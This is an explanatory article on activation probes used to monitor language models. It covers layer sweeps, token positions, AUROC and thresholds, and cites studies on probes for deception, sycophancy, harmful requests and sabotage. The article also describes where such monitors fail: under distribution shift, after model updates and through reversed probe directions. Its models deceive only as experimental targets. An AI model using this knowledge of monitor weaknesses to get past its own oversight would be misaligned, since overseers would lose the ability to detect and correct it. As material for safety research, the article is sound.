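# Where to read a language model's activations for safety probes: layer depth and token position

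## What a probe reads

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for some property a developer wants to catch, such as deception in the model's reply or a harmful request from the user. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one piece of text at one stage of its processing. The model already computes these vectors to write a reply, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse, drawing on work that Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*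 (2026).

A probe uses only a small part of what the model computes. Its builder has to choose which layers and tokens to read, and a bad choice can mean that the activations don't contain the information the probe is meant to detect.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes word fragments or punctuation marks. A token averages 3.94 characters of English in Meta's Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately.

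Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. For token $i$ after layer $\ell$ this is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

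where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a_i^{(k)}$ and $m_i^{(k)}$ are the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward network in layer $k$. Most probes read this vector. The residual stream is the only channel between layers and between positions, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out as a formal proposition, so anything a later layer uses about the earlier text has to pass through it. Information that one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do clear out old material.

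Attention in these models is causal, meaning that when the model computes the vector for token $i$, its attention block reads only from positions up to $i$ (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Later tokens do not exist yet when the model generates a token, but they do exist during training, so a mask enforces the same rule there. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, and the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, then gives those positions a weight of zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

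A probe at a given token can only find information from that token and the ones before it. If one user types "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" and another types "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?", the model computes the same vectors for both at the word "kill", at every layer, so no probe reading there can separate them. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the vector at a prompt's last token can draw on every earlier token. Experiments are needed to show whether that vector actually holds the relevant information in a form a simple classifier can use. A token's vectors also never change once the model has computed them, so a monitor can score each token as it arrives without rescoring earlier ones.

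### The grid of layers and tokens

A model's activations on a text form a grid with one row per layer, one column per token and a vector in each cell. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. A text of 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters of English, produces 80 × 500 = 40,000 vectors, which contain about 328 million numbers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and vectors half as long, so the same text produces 16,000 vectors and about 66 million numbers.

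A reading location is a choice of cells in this grid. A layer's depth is its number divided by the model's number of layers, so layers can be compared across models of different sizes. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, read layer 31 of 80, a depth of 0.39. A probe's reading span is the set of tokens whose activations it may use, such as only those in the assistant's reply. If the span has more than one token, the probe also needs a pooling rule, such as averaging, to produce one score for the text.

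A signal can be spread very unevenly across the grid. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on a prompt asking whether the city of Chicago is in Canada, and on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Marks and Tegmark copied a single cell from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, let the model finish the computation, and measured how far its answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this across layers and tokens and found three clusters of cells that affected the answer. One was over the city's name, one was over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it, and one was at the end of the prompt, where the model had already formed its answer. They hypothesised that the model stores the truth of the statement in the second cluster, and they trained their probes there.

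### Linear probes

Layer-by-layer probing goes back to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked with networks that classify images. At each layer they trained a separate linear classifier on that layer's output, leaving the network itself unchanged, and they compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with hardly an interruption on the way down. (Language models often behave differently, with the best layer somewhere in the middle.)

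The result seems surprising because the network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that depth changes the form of the information, and a linear classifier needs it in a convenient form. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes a similar point about language models: the activations follow deterministically from the text, so an ideal classifier with all of that text could do at least as well as one with the activations. A probe uses distinctions the model has already computed, so it needs little extra compute. Unlike a whole layer, a single token's vector can gain information with depth, because it starts out holding little more than the token itself and attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

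A linear probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. It multiplies each entry of $h$ by its weight and adds up the results. For one cell of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that takes 8,192 weights and one constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far $h$ lies along it.

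Two common ways to find $w$ are logistic regression and difference of means. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average loss, where the loss is $-\log p$ for a positive example and $-\log(1-p)$ for a negative one. Researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. Difference of means sets $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and needs no optimisation.

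Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, along another that is not at right angles to it. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression may then tilt $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from topic. The tilt helps on texts like those in the training set, but $w$ no longer matches the truth direction. The difference of means avoids the tilt, and it classified Marks and Tegmark's true/false statements about as well.

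The difference of means has performed less well in other tests. For harmful requests, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports an AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.741 for the difference of means and 0.806 for a learned direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that logistic regression did better on deception and high-stakes conversations, while the difference of means did better on sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim. The methods are also less distinct than their formulas suggest. In the harmful-request study, the learned probe was almost identical to the difference of means when trained with 100 examples per class and the heaviest penalty on its weights.

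### From labelled texts to an alarm

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe is a small example. They put each of 306 true facts into two conversations. The system prompt (the developer's opening instruction) described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In both, the assistant's reply was the same fact with its last five words cut off. They ran the conversations through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, saved the activations of the reply's tokens at one layer, and trained probes to tell the two groups apart, holding out a fifth of the facts for testing. They excluded the system prompt's tokens because a probe could otherwise have succeeded just by detecting the word "deceptive".

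To turn the probe's score into an alarm, a developer chooses a threshold using validation data, which are labelled texts that were not used to fit the probe. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary, harmless prompts. The model then processes each new text once, the probe scores the activations, and the system can intervene if the score is above the threshold.

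### Measuring a probe

The usual headline figure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $S^+$ is the score of a random positive example and $S^-$ that of a random negative one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive text has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

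AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If all six scores rise by 0.3, AUROC is still 0.89, but a threshold of 0.55, which flagged no honest text before, now flags one honest text. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such shifts after ordinary model updates. Before the updates, they set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC in their main tests changed by more than 0.0058.

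A developer who has to handle the alarms will therefore care more about the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of real cases the probe catches when the threshold allows it to flag, say, 1% of harmless texts. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, 1% is 10,000 false alarms a day. Probes tend to look much weaker on this measure. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. One of Gao's monitors, which combined activations with features of the visible text, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Another, with an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of 38 cases at that setting, though Gao had set a minimum of 40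 cases for that test in advance.

Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives a probe catches and the share of negatives it lets through. This corrects for rare classes. If 1% of requests are harmful, a probe that never fires is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold, and some comparisons choose the threshold differently for different methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy for probes at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but for rival methods it uses the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, and therefore balanced accuracy.

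The choice of test data can matter more than any of this. In-distribution testing uses held-out texts of the same kind as the training texts, and out-of-distribution testing uses texts of a different kind. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts, but the best scored only 0.722 on two other deception datasets combined. The best score was 0.992 on the dataset where the honest and deceptive replies were word for word the same, as in training, but 0.706 on the one where the model played a character and the replies themselves differed. A probe can do well in distribution by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the target in the training texts. Marks and Tegmark mention earlier truth probes that failed on statements containing the word "not".

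### What the probe is meant to detect

Research on safety probes covers several targets that are easy to confuse, and they need not show at the same tokens.

The narrowest target is a false statement that the model believes to be false, which excludes simple mistakes. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, acknowledges that it is controversial whether today's AI systems have beliefs at all. Researchers who use the word here need some test of what the model treats as true, such as its answers in neutral settings. Causal attention matters for this target because a statement becomes false only at a certain point. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains no error until the last word.

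*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, and distinguishes it from both error and stating a known falsehood without deceptive intent. Intent may be detectable before any false word appears, which is why Bajwa and Poesio could look for it in replies that broke off halfway through a true sentence. However, deceptive intent is hard to label. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be carrying out a trained reflex, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so a high score on a "deception" dataset may reflect one of these simpler behaviours.

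A probe can look for a harmful request in the user's message before the model starts its reply. Kramár and colleagues' probes do this for requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because attackers' requests closely resemble those of people defending their own systems.

McKenzie and colleagues probe for high-stakes situations, in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. A situation can be high-stakes without anyone meaning harm, as when a patient asks for medical advice. The evidence may be spread over the whole exchange and come from any speaker. When Bajwa and Poesio tested for high-stakes situations in real conversations, they read the tokens of the system prompt, the user and the assistant. Their high-stakes training examples had a median of 58 tokens to read, compared with six for deception.

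## How probe accuracy changes with layer depth

Researchers usually choose which layer to read by running a layer sweep. They run a set of labelled texts through the model and save the activations at every layer. They then train a separate probe on each layer, keeping the texts, reading span and training settings the same, and plot each probe's accuracy against depth. The sweep takes little compute because the model processes each text only once and the probes are tiny.

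Accuracy has to be measured on texts the probe did not train on. Labelled texts are often scarce, so most sweeps use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the texts into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The layer's score is the average of the five results. Bajwa and Poesio keep the honest and deceptive versions of a fact in the same part, so every test fact is new to the probe.

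McKenzie and colleagues' layer sweep for their high-stakes probe gave a typical result. On their synthetic training data, accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31 for the probe, based on an earlier run. On two smaller models they tested only every fifth layer, which is enough to find a broad peak but could miss a narrow one.

### Rise, peak and decline

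*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes across the layers of six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two DeepSeek versions trained further for reasoning. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics and nutrition, reduced each to two options, and told the model to write a short, persuasive argument for one of them. An argument for the wrong option counted as deceptive. A second model checked that the arguments followed the instructions, and the researchers then applied a logistic-regression probe to the activations at the last token of each argument.

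Probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, about what guessing would give. It then rose to a peak and fell slightly towards the final layers. The paper's abstract places the peak in the middle layers, but the caption of its main plot puts it at about two-thirds of the model's depth.

Peak accuracy depended on the model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did little better than guessing, so no layer was worth choosing. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they reached about 80%, and on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model they reached about 90%.

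Each of these models wrote its own arguments, and the larger ones were better at writing deceptive ones. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the largest one's. A probe on a small model may therefore do badly because the model represents deception poorly, or because its deceptive arguments are poor examples. The gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models suggests that training matters as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues found only a weak effect of size among larger models. Their high-stakes probes had a mean AUROC of 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.913 on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

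Probes for harmful content and for harmful actions both score highest before the last layer. The scores here are F1, which combines the share of real cases a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that F1 for harmful content peaked at about 79% in the middle layers and was lower at the last layer. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) probed transcripts of AI agents using software tools. On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, F1 peaked at 80.9% at layer 22 and was still 79.0% at the last layer.

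Jiao and Anderson also built pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions. The only difference was that one transcript's description of the tool the agent called left out information, which made the call unsafe. A difference-of-means direction inside general-purpose models scored the unsafe transcript higher in up to 98% of pairs. This signal, too, peaked at intermediate layers and weakened towards the last. Three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, had outputs no better than chance on the same pairs, although a probe inside them ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

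### Three properties in one model

These studies differ in their models, texts and probes, so their curves are hard to compare. Bajwa and Poesio ran the same sweep for three properties on one model, the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they averaged the activations over the reading span, trained a difference-of-means probe, and measured its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They chose the earliest layer with the highest score.

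For deception, they used the pairs of truncated facts described above. For high stakes, they contrasted user messages written by GPT-4o, such as a request for help with a dam that might fail and a request for park ideas. In the sycophancy examples, a professor stated a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agreed with it or corrected it. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor was right and the assistant agreed, so a probe that only detected agreement could not classify every example correctly.

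The best layer for deception was 12, with an AUROC of 1.000. For sycophancy it was 19, with 0.940, and for high stakes it was 20, with 0.949.

The choice of layer 12 means little, however, because the deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, almost a third of the network. Layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, and Bajwa and Poesio's rule selects the earlier layer in a tie.

These differences are so small that a few odd examples can decide which layer scores highest, and a different random split of the facts could easily change the winner. Holding out a fifth of the 306 facts leaves about 245 pairs for the sweep, or 49 in each fold. Each fold's AUROC is therefore based on 49 × 49 = 2,401 comparisons of a deceptive text with an honest one. A score of 0.996 means that about ten of those comparisons came out the wrong way round, which could happen if a single honest text scored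 above ten deceptive ones.

All ten layers on the plateau separate these pairs almost perfectly, but they may not do equally well on other kinds of deception. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on other datasets only at layer 12, where the best AUROC on role-play conversations was 0.706. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached 0.964 on the same conversations with a probe at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model explains the gap. That is plausible, but using another layer from the plateau might also have narrowed it.

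### Do complex properties become readable later?

Bajwa and Poesio explain the order of their three layers by proposing that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Their deception probe only has to detect a contrast between two personas. The sycophancy probe has to combine the assistant's position with the truth of the user's claim, and the high-stakes probe has to assess a whole situation. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who saw linear structure emerge in later layers for more structurally complex statements.

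Three datasets on one model are weak evidence for a link between task complexity and layer depth. Sycophancy and high stakes are only one layer apart, so the only clear result is that deception came first, which would happen by chance one time in three. Text length could explain part of the order, since the high-stakes probe typically reads about ten times as many tokens as the deception probe, but it can't explain all of it, because the sycophancy replies are short too. Bajwa and Poesio also have no measure of complexity apart from their own description of each task, and they could easily have described the tasks differently to fit a different order.

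The deception probe's accuracy plateaus and is still almost perfect at layer 20, the best layer for the high-stakes probe. The sweep therefore supports the claim that deception becomes readable in early layers, but it doesn't show that those layers are the best place to read it.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. On Llama-3.3-70B, Apollo's deception layer is at a depth of 0.28 and McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes layer is at 0.39, so the deception layer is again the shallower of the two. But McKenzie and colleagues drew on the same high-stakes training data as Bajwa and Poesio, whose layer in the smaller model was at 0.63. Changing the model and the selection method moved the high-stakes layer about as far as changing the property from deception to high stakes did within the smaller model.

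Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a better-controlled test. Their main experiments also use Llama-3.1-8B. The probe always reads the last token of a statement and has to tell whether the statement is true. What varies is how much the model must work out:

- Some statements give a fact about a city, negate one, or join two.
- Others say how many cities in a list are in a given country.
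- The rest are sums with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52."

Probes for the factual statements became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic improved much later, and at layer 12 the AUROC for one-step sums was still only about 0.65. Probes for counting over five or six cities also worked only in later layers, but those for counting over two cities worked early. The model can handle the two-city version by checking two separate facts, and Poulis and colleagues infer that it does.

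They acknowledge that their harder statements also tend to be longer. But a one-step sum is much shorter than a sentence joining two facts about cities, and it becomes readable at a later layer. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and the number of steps the model has to carry out fits better.

Probes at deeper layers were not accurate on every task. At layer 25, the probe for five-city counting had an AUROC of 0.82, but the probe for three-step sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. A harder task can lower a probe's peak accuracy as well as move the peak to a deeper layer.

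These results support a link between depth and computation for true and false statements in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the same link explains Bajwa and Poesio's order, because nobody has counted the steps a model needs to recognise deception or high stakes.

### The layers that studies have chosen

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, probed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B layer by layer. They gave each model a factual statement and told it to judge the statement honestly, dishonestly, or with no instruction about honesty. The probe read the last token before the model's answer and predicted whether the instruction called for "True" or "False", not whether the model was lying. To stop the probe from succeeding by memorising words, they tested it on topics left out of training.

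Accuracy peaked at around layer 14 on Llama and layer 21 on Gemma. When Long and colleagues tested the probes on compound statements and open-domain claims, Llama's peak moved to layer 16. These peaks are approximate. In the appendix's layer-by-layer results, the highest score falls between layers 15 and 21 on Llama and between layers 21 and 29 on Gemma, depending on the instruction and the type of probe. For logistic regression, the reported spread around each of these scores is about 3 to 8 percentage points, larger than most differences between neighbouring layers. The Gemma results stop at layer 32 of 42.

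*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) provides a larger set of layer choices, covering ten lie-detection probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The table compares these choices with the others in this section.

| Study | Model | What the probe detects | Layer | Depth | Data behind the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, as reported by Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.3-70B | Deception | 22 of 80 | 0.28 | Not reported |
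| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High stakes | 31 of 80 | 0.39 | Training data, cross-validated |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | Llama-3.3-70B | Lies (ten probes) | 18 to 36 of 80 | 0.23 to 0.45 | Validation data for eight probes, role-play data for two |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Training data, cross-validated |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | Training data, cross-validated |
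| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | Training data, cross-validated |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Coming "True" or "False" | About 14 of 32 | 0.44 | Test data: the peak on held-out topics |
| Long and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Coming "True" or "False" | About 21 of 42 | 0.50 | Test data: the peak on held-out topics |
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Harmful agent transcripts | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | Validation data |
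| Boxo and colleagues | Six Qwen 2.5 models | Arguments for wrong answers | Not given | About 0.67 | Peak of the reported curves; data split not stated |

The depths in the table range from 0.23 to 0.67, a span of almost half the network. The depths chosen for Llama-3.3-70B are all less than 0.5, while every other model in the table has a peak or a chosen layer at 0.5 or deeper, so a depth that works on one model is only a rough guide for another. Papers also number layers differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts from zero, and counting from one would raise its depths by about 0.01. On a 32-layer model, the same change would add 0.03.

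The last column matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose all 32 layers of a model were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-looking layer would appear about 0.02 better than it was. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but a score is still biased upward if it comes from the same data used to choose the layer. Bajwa and Poesio, and McKenzie and colleagues, avoid this by choosing the layer on training data and reporting results on other data. Long and colleagues report peak accuracy on the test topics, which is fine for studying the model but would overstate how well a deployed probe would do.

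Reading activations too early often lowers a probe's accuracy more than reading them too late. With the honest instruction, Long and colleagues' better probe for Llama was most accurate at layer 17, at 83.6%. Its accuracy was 77.2% four layers earlier, at layer 13, and 81.6% fifteen layers later, at the last layer. A late layer can still be a poor choice, though. For Gemma with the dishonest instruction, the same type of probe fell from 87.1% at layer 24 to 74.6% at layer 32. With the honest instruction, its accuracy hardly changed between those layers.

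### Early layers that look good and fail

Probes on early layers can score very well in a layer sweep and still be a bad choice. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," and these were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," however, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

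A simple model of the activations, which Long and colleagues also use for one of their probes, shows how this can happen. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on ordinary statements finds a direction proportional to $t_G + t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is proportional to

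$$\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The gap is always positive for ordinary statements, but it is negative for negated statements whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. The probe then labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this account. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in deeper layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. A sweep on ordinary statements alone would not reveal this change. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for their deception probe on the same model. They trained it on a different contrast, so it may not have the same fault, but its perfect score in the sweep does not rule out a similar one.

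In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 for two lie-detection probes, but both probes were weak or close to chance on most evaluations. The researchers switched to layers 22 and 36, which they chose using role-play data, but performance at these layers was inconsistent. On five evaluations, one probe's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.65 at layer 4 and from 0.17 to 0.86 at layer 22, where it was much better on some kinds of lie and much worse on others.

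Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also found, in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, that the better depth depended on the type of deception. They trained deception probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at depths of 0.20 and 0.66, choosing 0.66 because of Boxo and colleagues' curves. On a game in which the model pretends to be something it isn't, the logistic-regression probe's AUROC rose from 0.76 at the early layer to 0.84 at the later one. On conversations in which the model denies knowing the user's gender, it rose from 0.40 to 0.56. But on multiple-choice questions that the model answers wrongly in a harmful context, such as helping to make a bioweapon, it fell from 0.64 to 0.31.

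Moustafa and colleagues conclude that early layers separate this last group better, and suggest that deeper layers may lose surface features the probe relies on. But reversing the probe's scores would turn the later layer's AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69, slightly better than the early layer's 0.64. The later layer may therefore separate honest from deceptive answers at least as well, but in the opposite direction from the training data. This doesn't help a developer who doesn't know about the reversal, but it means that the probe fails to transfer, and the layer may still contain the relevant information. The study tested only two depths and ran no significance tests, so it cannot show which layer is best for either group.

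### When the last layers do best

In *SafeSwitch* (2025), probes kept improving with depth, and those in the last few layers reached F1 scores above 85%. These probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model was about to give an unsafe response, whereas most probes with mid-depth peaks detect something already in the text, such as a harmful request or a deceptive argument. The model prepares its next token in the last layers, where the *SafeSwitch* probes did best.

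*ForeSight* (2026) also forecasts harmful replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, its last-layer probe had a mean F1 of 60.90, compared with 59.90 for the probe it lists as the best single-layer one. If the last layer was a candidate, the best layer was presumably chosen on other data, since the last layer scored higher on the test data. The difference is small, but it suggests that the layer that scores best in a sweep may not score best on new texts.

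However, probes that predict what the model will do next don't always work best in the last layers. Long and colleagues' probes predict the model's answer from the token just before it. On Llama, they were most accurate near the middle layers and only slightly less accurate by the end. These probes predicted a one-word verdict on a fact, while those in *SafeSwitch* predicted whether a whole response would be safe. The two studies also used different models and data, so we can't tell from them which difference changes the best layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which probes for sabotage and deception, reads activations at six fixed depths between 0.3 and 0.9 instead of relying on one.

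## Why middle layers often work best

A typical layer curve rises, peaks somewhere inside the network and then falls a little, although later layers as a whole can't contain more information about the text than earlier ones. The formal version of this limit is the data processing inequality. If $X$ is the full set of activations at one layer, $t(X)$ the full set at a later layer and $Y$ the label, then

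$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and a linear probe is a very weak reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They define the information that a limited family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use as

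$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing $X$. The loss is $-\log$ of the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors, this measures how much of the information is linearly usable, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. Unlike mutual information, it can grow with further computation.

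Consider a probe that has to detect whether an assistant's reply is true when the assistant agrees or disagrees with a user's claim. Let $c$ be +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let $a$ be +1 if the assistant agrees and −1 if it disagrees. The reply is true when $ac = 1$. If an activation contains only $a$ and $c$, as two separate entries, they determine whether the reply is true, but a linear probe can't use them to separate true replies from false ones. It gives true replies the scores $\pm(w_a + w_c)$ and false replies the scores $\pm(w_a - w_c)$, plus a constant. If all four combinations of $a$ and $c$ are equally common, its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Once a layer adds the product $ac$ as a third entry, a linear probe can classify every reply correctly. If a later layer erased that entry, the AUROC would return to 0.5, even though $a$ and $c$ were still present.

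*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in a seven-layer model of a board game. Linear probes at layer 4 distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy, a result that the survey emphasizes depended on the choice of labels. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so a probe for colour has the same problem as the one for true replies.

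A token's vector can gain information through attention and is unlikely to lose it completely in later layers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, given random initial weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at their last tokens. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof has exceptions, such as models with rounded weights, but in general the last token's final vector identifies the prompt. So when a last-token probe gets worse in late layers, the information has probably become harder to read.

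Researchers have proposed several reasons why probes should work best on middle layers, and more than one may be right. Most of the evidence comes from general tasks, such as classifying a text's topic or sentiment, or clustering texts by meaning. Applying this evidence to probes for deception or harmful requests is an inference.

### Early layers have not yet combined the context

The simplest explanation for why probe performance rises after the early layers is that those layers have not finished gathering information from the relevant words. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured how the predictions changed. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, but they held up well when middle layers were deleted or swapped. Early layers also attended disproportionately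 to the previous five tokens.

Lad and colleagues concluded that early layers mostly join neighbouring tokens into words and names, and that the next layers build more abstract features from them. They caution that the boundaries between these stages are fuzzy. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the conclusion about early layers. It used causal interventions and found that every architecture it tested joins split words mainly in its early layers.

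If this account is right, a label that depends on one word should be readable in very early layers, and a label that needs more context or computation should become readable later. Both predictions hold up fairly well. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identified the current token best in the earliest layers. Poulis and colleagues' probes for arithmetic became accurate much later than their probes for simple facts. But missing context can't explain why accuracy falls after the peak, because many earlier layers could already have added that context.

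### Late layers turn towards the next token

A language model's last layers have to predict the next token, and features that were useful for understanding the text may be of little use for that. To see when the prediction forms, Lad and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after every layer, a technique called the logit lens. In the first half of the network, the result got only slightly closer to the model's actual prediction. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appeared around the midpoint and were most numerous at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last few layers, more neurons lowered the probability of particular tokens than raised it. Lad and colleagues suggest that the neurons that lower it may also delete features from earlier layers.

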